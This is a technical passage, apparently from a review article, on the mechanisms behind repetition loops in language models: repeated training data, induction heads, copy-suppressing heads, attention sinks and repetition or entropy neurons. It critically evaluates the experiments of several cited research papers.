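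Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in this middle range, the model can memorize the sample, but doing so uses up much of the network. A rough calculation shows why training might still favour memorization. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half that size has about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has 0. If a tenth of the tokens are repeats and memorizing them takes half the network, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0.

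Repeated training data harmed copying the most. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. With 3% repeated data at the worst number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their general performance fell by no more than a 15% cut in size would cause. Induction heads also got worse at finding the right place to copy from. In a test of one-layer models, "Pot" appeared late in a paragraph that mentioned the Potters many times. The model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% as the continuation, while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%.

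Most of Hernandez and colleagues' models predicted each further copy of the paragraph better than the last, as expected from self-reinforcement. A two-layer model showed no such improvement where the damage was greatest. The researchers did not measure loops, but such a model would presumably have trouble sustaining one. Removing duplicate documents from a corpus might therefore not reduce loops, and could even strengthen the copying that produces them.

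Repeated phrases within a single text seem to be what builds induction heads in the first place. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and varied two quantities. Frequency is how often a token A comes up again after an earlier "A B" in the same context. Reliability is how often B then follows A again. They trained 60 small two-layer models, each with a different combination, and checked which ones developed induction heads. A simple curve separated the successes from the failures:

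reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For an induction head to form, B has to follow in about 37% of cases if 10% of tokens are such recurrences, and in about 89% if only 1% are. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, which makes sense because copying doesn't help when the earlier continuation is a poor guide to the next one.

In models trained on natural text, the heads formed early and at a predictable time. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the number of training tokens needed from the number of texts per training step and the length of each text, and their estimates correlated with the observed values at 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Training on web text selected for more repeated word pairs made the heads stronger, but they did not form earlier.

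Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on repetitive text teaches a network to copy, and that copying then leads to loops. Aoyama and colleagues provide evidence for the first step. They did not test the second, and the models they trained had at most 350 million parameters.

### Models that learned from the same text

Vera Zúñiga tested whether models trained on the same text loop alike, as they might if repetitive text produces copying and copying produces loops. He ran his two-token test on 17 released models, from 96 random starts on each. His main measure, the fixed-point fraction φ, is the share of starts that end with one token repeating forever. He also recorded the modal share, the share of starts that end at the most common final token, whether or not the text stays there. He called a model a funnel if both figures were at least 0.30, and put it in the class "none" if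 φ was 0.10 or lower. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and they came from seven model families and five training corpora. All 17 models stayed in the same class when he repeated the test with a second set of random starts.

Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Among those with roughly 400 million parameters, Pythia had a φ of 0.458, while RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers, had 0.010 or less. GPT-Neo does not funnel, even though it is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia and was also trained on the Pile, so funnelling does not depend only on whether a model is a transformer. Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to dropping his claim if the smallest GPT-Neo and a Pythia of similar size fell into the same class. They fell into different classes, and the two families remained separate at every size he tried.

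| Model | Modal share | Fixed-point fraction φ | φ divided by modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.792 | 0.802 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.453 | 0.458 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.406 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.464 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.536 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.594 | 0.036 | 0.06 |

In six of these seven models, the most common final token was the line break. GPT-Neo 2.7B reached it from 0.594 of the starts, about 57 out of 96, but only three or four starts ended at any token that continued itself. Pythia-160M reached the line break less often, from 0.432 of the starts, and its φ was also 0.432. Vera Zúñiga sums this up as

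φ ≈ (share of starts that reach the common token) × (whether that token continues itself)

The last column of the table estimates the second factor. It is close to 1 for Pythia and close to 0 for GPT-Neo. (It can slightly exceed 1 because φ also counts starts that end at other self-continuing tokens.)

He suggests that the corpus fixes the first factor and something in the trained network fixes the second. The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ sharply in whether a line break is followed by another. But models trained on the same corpus did not always end at the same token. The smallest GPT-Neo usually ended at "side", the larger RWKV at "time", and the two Mamba models at "first" and "The".

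A φ of zero also doesn't rule out loops, because the fixed-point fraction counts only cycles of one token. In the two-token test, there are a finite number of token pairs, so a model must eventually return to one and repeat everything that followed. GPT-Neo may be repeating longer cycles that pass through a line break.

Removing near-duplicate documents from the training corpus made little difference. Pythia-410M had a φ of 0.458 when trained on the original Pile and 0.427 when trained on the deduplicated version. Vera Zúñiga himself puts little weight on this comparison. The deduplicated corpus ran out before training ended, so the model went through much of it a second time, which put some repetition back. Hernandez and colleagues also found serious damage only in a middle range of repeats, so the data explanation might not predict a difference here anyway.

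The census has severe limits, most of which he acknowledges. The models receive only two tokens and no prompt, and adding nine tokens of context can move a model into a different class. Nobody has established how φ relates to repetition in text a model generates normally. Among families trained on the Pile, Pythia is the only funnel family he could test. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order, any of which might be responsible. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

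Vera Zúñiga's comparison also can't overturn the training experiments, because he compared 17 models without changing any of them and could show only that they differ, not why. Li and colleagues could show a cause because they changed what their models could learn from and compared them with matched controls, but they tested only a few models, most of them small and trained in the same way. To find out what separates Pythia from GPT-Neo, someone would have to train both designs on the same text with the same tokenizer and schedule, and then vary one difference at a time.

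## Attention heads that copy text and heads that resist copying

The copying that repetitive text teaches a network takes place in its attention heads. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

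weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the head copies information from the values at those positions.

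### How two heads continue a sequence

In the token sequence a b c d e c d e, a shortened version of an example that Hiraoka and Inui use, the next token is c if the repetition continues. In the standard account, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, a transformer predicts this c using two attention heads, one in a lower layer and one in a higher layer.

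The lower one is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and adds that token's identity to the stream. At the second c, it adds the identity of the preceding token, e.

The higher one is the induction head. The last token in the sequence is e, so the head's query matches any key that encodes "preceded by e". Only the second c has such a key, so the head attends to it and raises the logit of c. Once the model has written c, the same two steps produce d, because both earlier d's came right after a c.

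The circuit works on any tokens, whatever they mean, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that even random strings reinforce themselves. It also suggests why each copy makes the next one more likely, since every cycle adds another matching position. Suppose that 100 tokens of other text come before a loop of three tokens, and that a matching key scores 3 while all other keys score 0. With m matching positions, their combined weight is

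m · e³ / (m · e³ + 100 + 2m)

This is 16% for one match, 48% for five, 63% for ten and 87% for a hundred, and it never exceeds 91%. Xu and colleagues measured a similar curve in the token probabilities. The calculation is idealized, and a real model has many heads that don't all behave alike.

In real text, one token can have several successors. In "the cat sat the dog ran", "the" comes before both "cat" and "dog", so a head that matches only one token has two places to copy from. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B handle such cases differently, and that their behaviour also depends on the context. Two induction heads may therefore promote different continuations of the same text.

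*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a training method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the training loss any token that an induction head could have predicted, so the model has little reason to develop this kind of copying circuit. The model was tested on 1,000 sequences of random tokens, each followed by a second copy with its last token missing, and had to supply that token. Its accuracy was 66% lower than that of an ordinarily trained model, and 89% lower with a variant of the method. This agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which hiding repeated words during training greatly reduced loops, although the random-token test measures copying rather than looping.

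### Heads that work against a repeat

Copying an earlier token is often a mistake. In "All's fair in love and", for example, a model might copy "love", which would be a poor continuation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in a later layer of GPT-2 Small whose main effect is to correct such mistakes.

The head acts when the layers below it predict a token that also occurs earlier in the text. Its query encodes the predicted token, so it matches the earlier occurrence and the head attends there. The head then lowers the token's logit, whereas an induction head would raise it. The more strongly the lower layers predict the token, the more the head lowers its logit.

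If a network contains heads of both types, whether it repeats depends on the balance between them. A loop could start because copying became stronger or because suppression didn't increase enough to offset it. A single head probably can't offset ever-stronger copying indefinitely, because its attention weights add up to 1, which limits how much it can subtract. This limit could explain lock-in, but McDougall and colleagues studied ordinary text and didn't test the explanation on loops.

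There is some evidence that networks learn to copy before they learn when not to. *Detection Without Suppression* follows models through training on sentences of the type "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. In all 15 training runs, accuracy fell below chance before it recovered. At this low point, Pythia-160M chose the right name 41% of the time, although a simple classifier could read from its activations, with 99% accuracy, whether a name had occurred twice. (That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier reached about 89% on a network with random weights.)

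A more telling experiment replaced the second "John" with a name that wasn't a repeat. It measured the change in the difference

logit(Mary) − logit(John).

At the low point early in training, the replacement increased this difference by 0.94, so the repeated name had been pushing the model toward repeating John. After the recovery, the same replacement reduced the difference by 4.13, so the repeated name was now pushing the model toward Mary. Heads that inhibit the repeated name eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the difference as heads that copy a name to the output.

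### When copying heads dominate

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that models get stuck when induction heads outweigh all the other heads, a condition they call toxicity. They asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. As the requested number grew, the models began to overshoot it, and beyond some point their answers became drastically longer. Common tokens triggered this more easily, while with rare tokens the models often stopped too early. Because the prompt requested repetition, the models were right to copy at first and failed only by not stopping, so loops that begin in ordinary prose may well be different.

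Wang and colleagues located the induction heads by activation patching. They gave the model a string of random tokens in which one token, the prefix, appeared twice, so that copying would reproduce whatever had followed it the first time. They then made a corrupted version by replacing the token to be copied. Finally, they ran the corrupted version again and again, each time giving one head the activation it had had in the clean run. The head's importance is the share of the lost logit that this restores:

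I = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

If the correct token has a logit of 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the head's importance is 0.25. They counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads. The toxicity ratio at a step of generation is those heads' share of the total importance:

τ = Σ |I| over induction heads / Σ |I| over all heads

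A step counted as toxic if the ratio τ was at least 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B, τ rose steeply while the model was repeating a token and stayed fairly low on two benchmarks of ordinary questions.

The term "toxicity" overstates what the ratio shows. Wang and colleagues chose the induction heads because they matter for copying, so their large share during a copying task is not surprising. The ratio also can't show that induction heads suppress the others, because it rises whether the others become less important or the induction heads become more important. For example, if the two groups each have a total importance of 3, τ is 0.5. It rises to about 0.65 if the other heads fall to 1.6 or the induction heads rise to 5.6, with the other total staying at 3.

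The theory comes with a proof that entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, collapses under toxicity. But the proof assumes that the distribution starts at maximum entropy and that one token then takes nearly all the probability, which is more or less the collapse it was meant to prove.

Their intervention is better evidence. They divided the output of each induction head by log(t + 2), where t is the number of the generation step. With natural logarithms, this leaves the heads at 43% of their strength at step 8 and 16% at step 512. If importance shrinks in the same proportion, the new ratio is

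τ′ = τ / ((1 − τ) · log(t + 2) + τ),

so a ratio of 0.9 at step 512 would fall to 0.59, below the threshold. They compared this with dividing by t and with simply halving the heads' output, using a request for 512 repetitions.

| Change to induction heads | Copies written when asked for 512 | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | ran on uncontrollably | 2.21 |
| Divided by log(t + 2) | 118.9 | 2.25 |
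| Divided by t | 186.7 | 2.27 |
| Halved | ran past the length limit | 2.31 |

Weakening the heads ended the runaway repetition. Wang and colleagues also write that the model then accurately followed requests for up to 512 copies, but their table seems to contradict this. If its figures are counts of copies, as the caption indicates, the model stopped less than a quarter of the way through, and dividing by t came closer to the target than the logarithmic method they recommend.

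The experiment also didn't include a comparison that weakened a random 2% of heads, so the result doesn't show that induction heads matter more than other heads. The method weakens copying based on the length of the output, whether or not the model is looping, so it also affects long answers that are good. The small change in perplexity is only weak evidence that the method is harmless, because the model could still have become worse at using examples or names from its prompt.

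### The same loop with different heads

If induction heads alone produce spontaneous loops, those loops should depend on the same heads as deliberate copying. Mahaut and Franzon tested this by making a model write the same loop from two kinds of prompt.

Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 human-written sentences, cut each to its first 50 characters and let Pythia-1.4B continue them for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the model fell into a loop, typically with a cycle of about 25 tokens. In samples of 1,000 sentences, the rate was 98.9% for Pythia-70M and 83.1% for Pythia-6.9B. They kept the prompts that had led to loops and, if the loop had started late, added the model's output up to the start of the loop. They call these natural prompts.

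Each natural prompt was paired with a copying prompt, which presented the repeated phrase twice without its original context. One such phrase was "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes." Every copying prompt produced the same loop as its natural prompt, token for token, so any difference inside the network had to come from the text before the loop.

In the paper's first version, from April 2025, the model was confident from the first cycle after natural prompts. With copying prompts, its confidence started much lower and rose sharply at about the second cycle, after which the two conditions converged. The experiment's design probably explains part of the initial gap. Mahaut and Franzon had selected natural prompts for which the model preferred the loop at every step, but for copying prompts they first measured confidence after a single copy of the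 phrase, without the context that had made the phrase likely.

They next estimated how each head affected the loop. They trained a linear map to translate the heads' outputs into probabilities over the vocabulary and calculated

contrast = p(token that continues the loop) − p(most likely other token).

A positive contrast means the head favours the loop. (The paper's formula applies the softmax after the subtraction, which would make negative values impossible. The paper reports some, so the subtraction presumably comes last.) In the table, L4H4 is head 4 in layer 4.

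| Head | After natural prompts | After copying prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | jumps at cycle 2, then fades | strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | jumps at cycle 2, still near 0.15 around cycle 8 | fades after cycle 2 and falls below 0 |
| L8H12 | settles around 0.15 | negative |
| L10H2 | never above 0.05 | around 0.15 |
| Others | nearly all favour the loop a little | most close to 0, a few as low as −0.18 |

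L4H4 and L9H9 take part in repetition after both natural and copying prompts. After natural prompts, they become active only when the text contains two copies of the phrase, which a copying prompt contains from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins in some other way and that its first few repetitions then activate the copying heads. This fits the two-stage account of loops, with the copying heads responsible for lock-in.

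The heads with a negative contrast appeared only after copying prompts, and they grew in number and strength with each cycle. Heads that suppress copying would behave this way as the rest of the network became more certain of the loop token. Mahaut and Franzon consider suppression possible but leave the role of these heads open.

By the eighth cycle, both inputs consist mostly of some 200 tokens of the same loop and differ only in a short opening, so it is hard to explain why L8H12 still supports the loop in one condition and opposes it in the other. Either the opening still matters a great deal, or the measure reflects something besides the loop. The contrast between conditions was also weaker in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads for both. Results from Pythia-6.9B looked more like those from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon trust them less because they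 ran the larger model at reduced precision.

They also switched from greedy decoding to top-p sampling. Given the title of a pirated *Justice League* film as a natural prompt, the model repeated a similar title for *Mortal Kombat* under greedy decoding. With p at 0.2, it repeated the *Justice League* title instead, and with p at 0.6 it wrote about a film with a strong female lead and didn't loop. The copying prompt produced the *Mortal Kombat* loop at every setting, even with p at 1. Across the whole set, sampling changed what the model repeated after natural prompts more than whether it repeated anything. The exact wording of loops from copying prompts changed much less, especially when the prompt contained several copies.

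Models do behave differently on copying prompts and natural prompts, but the same induction heads might produce both behaviours. A copying prompt contains little except the phrase to be copied, while a natural prompt contains other phrases that could start their own loops.

### Reading a head's role and testing it

Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch off any heads, so their results show which heads carry information about the loop, not which heads are necessary for it. They trained their map to match the model's final output, so it can pick up information in a head that the later layers never use. It can also miss heads that matter indirectly. A previous-token head might have a contrast near zero because it need not raise the next token's logit itself, even though the induction head would have nothing to match without it and so couldn't find where to read.

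Attention weights can also mislead about whether a head copies text or resists copying. Hiraoka and Inui counted a head as an induction head, or as what they call a self-finding head, if it gave more than 0.5 of its attention to the relevant earlier tokens after the second repetition. By this measure, induction heads were most common in layer 14 of Gemma-2B's 18 layers. But after the sequence a b c d e c d e, an induction head attends to the earlier c and promotes c as the next token, while a copy-suppressing head attends to an earlier c and demotes it. A rule based on attention alone could count both as induction heads, although they have opposite effects on the loop.

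Different heads may take part in copying different tokens and still perform the same function. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) had five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy sequences of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. They then extracted 75 circuits, sets of components that together account for the copying. The differences in structure between circuits did not correspond to differences in function, even though the circuits appeared specialized for different kinds of tokens. Dutta and Gurevych call this phantom specialization.

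Their result doesn't carry over directly, because Mahaut and Franzon's two conditions led to loops made of exactly the same tokens. But the text before the loop differed, and that might be enough for the model to use different heads to do the same thing. L8H12 and L10H2 could therefore be copying in much the same way.

Ablation could help decide whether natural loops have a mechanism of their own. If they do, switching off L8H12 should end many of them and leave loops from copying prompts mostly intact, while switching off L10H2 should do the reverse. Switching off random heads in the same layers should have neither effect. Not finding these effects would be harder to interpret, because other heads may take over when one is switched off. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, repetition continued even after they halved the output of every induction head. Switching off a head may also affect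 neurons in later layers, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) considers these heads and neurons together.

### Why long repetition can make a model change the subject

Some models, when asked to repeat a single word, do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text, sometimes including passages they appear to have memorized in training. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks.

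A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when the text contains nothing useful for it. Trained models usually put the unneeded attention on the first token, which acts as a sink. Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 creates this sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early layer are activated by the mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. The resulting vector has an unusually large norm (length), and heads in later layers attend to it heavily.

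The marking works without any direct record of position. Heads in LLaMA-2's first layer tend to attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so these heads can attend only to the token itself, which gives it a distinctive output. A long run of identical tokens creates nearly the same situation, because almost everything a head can attend to is another copy.

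A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose k tokens come before n copies of a word, and that exp(score) for any of those k tokens is at most r times as large as for a copy. The earlier tokens then receive a total weight of at most

k · r / (k · r + n).

With k = 5 and r = 4, this limit is 50% after 20 copies and 2% after 1,000. The rest of the weight falls on the copies. In the first layer, the copies have identical value vectors, because LLaMA-2 encodes position only in queries and keys. The average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the head's output approaches what it would be if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that the whole transformer's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word on its own.

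The neurons then respond to the repeated word as if it were the first token. Its norm grows, and later layers attend to it as a sink. The number of repetitions needed varies greatly.

| Model | Repetitions before a sink forms |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Wang and colleagues may have seen models overshoot instead of changing the subject partly because they asked for at most 512 copies. Llama 3, which they also tested, needs thousands of copies before a sink forms.

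Yona and colleagues tested the explanation by setting the suspected neurons' activations to zero. This sharply reduced the norms of both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons produce the high norms in both cases. Not every repeated word triggers these neurons. In LLaMA-2, long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" created no sink, and the way the first layer marks the first token was specific to that model.

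They then wrote a patch that prevents repeated words from acquiring a large norm while preserving the large norm of the first token, the true sink. The patch records the sink neuron's activation at the second token of the input, where it is normally small, and sets the neuron to that value at every later position. In one example, the patched LLaMA-1 kept repeating a word as requested.

The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2 gained 0.97 points on one of them and changed by less than 0.25 on the others. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on a truthfulness test, and Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each of the five. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which seems fair for the LLaMA models and slightly generous for Mistral. Their paper shows examples of the repair but no success rate, so it's unclear how often the patch works.

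Sinks probably don't get models out of most ordinary loops. The calculation above assumes a single repeated token. A loop of 25 different tokens has many different value vectors, and their average need not resemble any one of them. Without the patch, for example, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating the word "poem" and began an essay about the United States in the 19th century. After a few sentences, it was repeating two of them, one about social change and one about industry and population growth.

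## Neurons that become active during repetition

After a layer's attention heads copy information from earlier in the text, the layer's feed-forward neurons process the result. Some of these neurons are much more active inside a loop than before it. They could help cause the loop, merely respond to it, or counteract it.

### Scoring a neuron

Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons that become active during repetition in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They had each model generate text from ten randomly sampled tokens and kept 1,000 looping texts per model, each with at least 50 tokens before and after the loop began. One of Pythia's texts describes adding a little more salt to a recipe, then pepper, garlic powder, onion powder and oregano, and then adding a little more basil over and over.

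For every neuron n, they averaged the activation over the 30 tokens before the onset and over the 30 tokens starting at the onset, across all 1,000 texts. The score is the difference:

Δ(n) = (mean activation after onset) − (mean activation before onset)

This example uses an invented neuron and only two texts, with three tokens on each side of the onset of repetition. Before the onset, the neuron's activations are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the first text and 0, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second, with a mean of 0.1. After the onset, they are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first text and 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 in the second, with a mean of 0.8. The neuron's score is the difference between the two means, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

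Hiraoka and Inui ranked all neurons by this score and called the top-ranked ones repetition neurons. Only a few had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the loop continued, much as token probabilities rise under self-reinforcement.

The onset is the second appearance of the repeated phrase, so in loops with short cycles the first copy falls in the "before" window. The score then compares a phrase with its own repetition, so a neuron is less likely to score highly just because it responds to words like "basil".

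But the score measures only how active a neuron is, so two neurons with a score of 0.7 may have opposite effects on the next-token prediction. The search also excludes neurons that become inactive when repetition starts, because their scores are negative, even though their inactivity might be what lets the loop begin. And because the score is an average, it can't distinguish a neuron moderately active in every loop from one extremely active in a few.

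Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, had already used the term "repetition neurons" for neurons they selected by effect. They studied LLaMA-2-7B, which sometimes repeats itself when translating. For a neuron with activation a, their score is

a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0),

where P is the probability of the repeated phrase as a function of that neuron's activation. In other words, the score estimates how much probability the phrase would lose if the neuron were at zero. They calculated it for the phrase's second copy and again for its first, took the top 300 neurons from each ranking, and discarded any that appeared in both. This removed neurons that simply help to produce the phrase. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons that remained.

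Setting those five neurons to zero reduced repetition in Chinese-to-English translation by 8.57%. Zeroing only the neurons that the search found in every translation direction raised the reduction to 25.71%. Only 0.35% of translations repeated before the intervention, so the larger reduction amounts to about 9 fewer repetitive translations in 10,000. Repetition was more common in English-to-German translation, at 1.41%, and the refined method reduced it by 27.66%. Translation quality barely changed.

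### Where the neurons are

Hiraoka and Inui took the top 0.5% of neurons, about 1,475 in Gemma-2B, and counted how many were in each layer. In all four models, the final layer had the most, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the middle neurons detect repetition and the final ones drive the model to copy earlier text.

This is a reasonable guess, since the final layer's output goes almost directly into the logits. But a neuron's position doesn't establish its function, and the pattern doesn't hold in the larger Gemma-7B, where repetition neurons were mainly in the final layer. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the division into detecting and copying neurons as a finding.

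### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the neurons matter, Hiraoka and Inui generated another 100 looping texts per model. They set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where each loop began and let the model continue. This removed up to 25% of the loops, more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did.

In one text, Gemma-2B listed things to love about a home, then kept repeating "The driveway?" When Hiraoka and Inui set 600 repetition neurons to zero, the model wrote "The driveway?" once and went on to a normal paragraph about the home. They suggest that some of the neurons had sustained the question form and others the word "driveway", but they did not separate the two groups.

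They also varied the search settings in Gemma-2B. Using more texts in the search barely changed which layers the neurons were in. Averaging over 10 or 15 tokens instead of 30 worked best, and with the best settings the intervention removed up to 35% of the loops. That figure is probably a little high because it is the best result from many settings.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, and they ask what causes the other 70%. The 30% is better read as the success rate of switching these neurons off, since in most cases the model kept looping without them. It can't be treated as a share of a fixed total, because if switching off either of two components could end a loop, that loop would count fully toward both, and the shares could add up to more than 100%.

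The comparison with random neurons also somewhat favours the repetition neurons. Most neurons are nearly inactive at any given moment, so setting a random one to zero often changes very little, whereas repetition neurons were selected for being active after the onset of repetition. A stricter comparison would use neurons from the same layers that are just as active during the loop but were equally active before it. If zeroing those neurons removed fewer loops, that would show that the rise in activation matters, and not only how much zeroing disturbs the model.

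Switching off repetition neurons had a weaker effect in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B. Larger models may have more ways of sustaining a loop, but two models from one family are too few to tell.

### Switching the neurons on

For the opposite test, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 texts without loops and added 1.0 to the activations of the repetition neurons from the 51st token onward. The more neurons they changed, the more texts looped. Doing the same to random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer.

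Random neurons can also cause loops, so inducing a loop is not enough to show that repetition neurons have a special role. Any disturbance may make a network start repeating, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states contribute. Only the loops beyond those that random neurons cause are evidence for something specific to repetition neurons.

The disturbance was also large. Adding 1.0 to the invented neuron would raise it from 0.1 to 1.1, well above its average of 0.8 inside a loop. Raising 500 neurons this way pushed Gemma-2B's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text above 100, and raising 800 did the same to LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both models then predicted text of any kind very poorly.

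One example does look more like copying than a breakdown. Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains when the intervention began, just after the word "The" at the start of a sentence. It finished that sentence normally, then copied a sentence from before the intervention, about sinks being durable and easy to clean, and alternated between the two sentences.

Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that the neurons encourage copying from the context instead of just promoting tokens that are easy to repeat. The delay supports their interpretation, because directly promoting one token should have changed the next word. But the text was already repetitive. Even without the intervention, the model wrote the same first sentence, which closely resembles an earlier one about adding "a touch of class". Hiraoka and Inui also don't show how intervening on random neurons affected this text,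 and that might have set off the same copying.

### Active in a loop but working against it

A neuron can become very active during repetition and still make the model less certain that the text will repeat. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. In the final layer, the neurons whose activations changed most during the second copy were entropy neurons, which regulate how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens.

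An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. But the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size before computing the logits. The added vector takes up part of that size, so everything else shrinks and the logits move closer together. For example, if the logits go from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, the leading token's probability falls from 87% to 67%, as it would at a higher temperature.

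Stolfo and colleagues then kept the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its average during the first copy. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. They suggest that it guards against confident mistakes. Identifying repetition neurons only by rising activation would include this neuron without revealing that it reduces confidence.

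Hiraoka and Inui's ablations might not reveal it either. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, and entropy neurons hardly change which token that is. Switching one off would therefore leave most greedy loops unchanged, although it could make a loop harder to leave under random sampling. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Gemma-2B as well, so some of that model's repetition neurons may be entropy neurons.

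The problem also occurs outside repetition. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text, and removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's output.

### The cost to in-context learning

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked what else a model loses when they switch off the components associated with loops. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons and 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers. They used the same score Δ to identify repetition neurons and grouped them by whether they were in early layers (the first fifth), middle layers (40% to 60% of the way up) or late layers (the last fifth). They defined induction heads as the attention heads that attended most strongly to the correct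 earlier token when random sequences repeated.

The model then had to classify short sequences using labeled examples in its prompt. Half of the sequences followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and were labeled "Foo". The rest had no pattern and were labeled "Bar". Doan and colleagues measured recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly, before and after setting 250 neurons to zero or removing the top 3% of induction heads. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, for sequences with a pattern when the prompt contained ten examples.

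| Pattern | Example | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off | Induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X H X H | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| Recursion | V D D D | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Centre-embedding | X B V B X | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit and animal | grape shark | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | pumpkin scooter | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

Early neurons made almost no difference, and removing 3% of heads at random cost at most about 5 points. (The paper's text sometimes attributes the collapse to three heads, but its tables give these figures for 3% of heads, which is 31.)

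These losses overstate the damage to the model's ability to tell the classes apart, because part of the drop apparently comes from the model answering "Bar" more often. Without its induction heads, the model became better at labelling sequences that had no pattern. In the repetition task, recall fell by 76.7 points for sequences with a pattern and rose by 14.5 points for those without. The classes were equally large, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two, a fall of about 31 points. For centre-embedding with five examples, the changes in recall were −57.7 and +42.9 points, and accuracy fell by only about 7 points.

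The small effect of the middle neurons counts against the idea that they detect repetition, because without detectors the model should have failed to recognize X H X H. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later layers can compensate, but they still call the middle neurons detectors in their conclusion. Score may also explain part of the difference in effect between the middle and late neurons. Most high-scoring neurons are in the late layers, so the 250 late neurons probably had higher scores than the 250 middle ones.

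### Removing heads and neurons together

Switching off both the induction heads and the late repetition neurons lowered recall on patterned sequences by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, and by as much as 96. Removing random heads and random neurons together had almost no effect. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect the repeated structure and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repetition.

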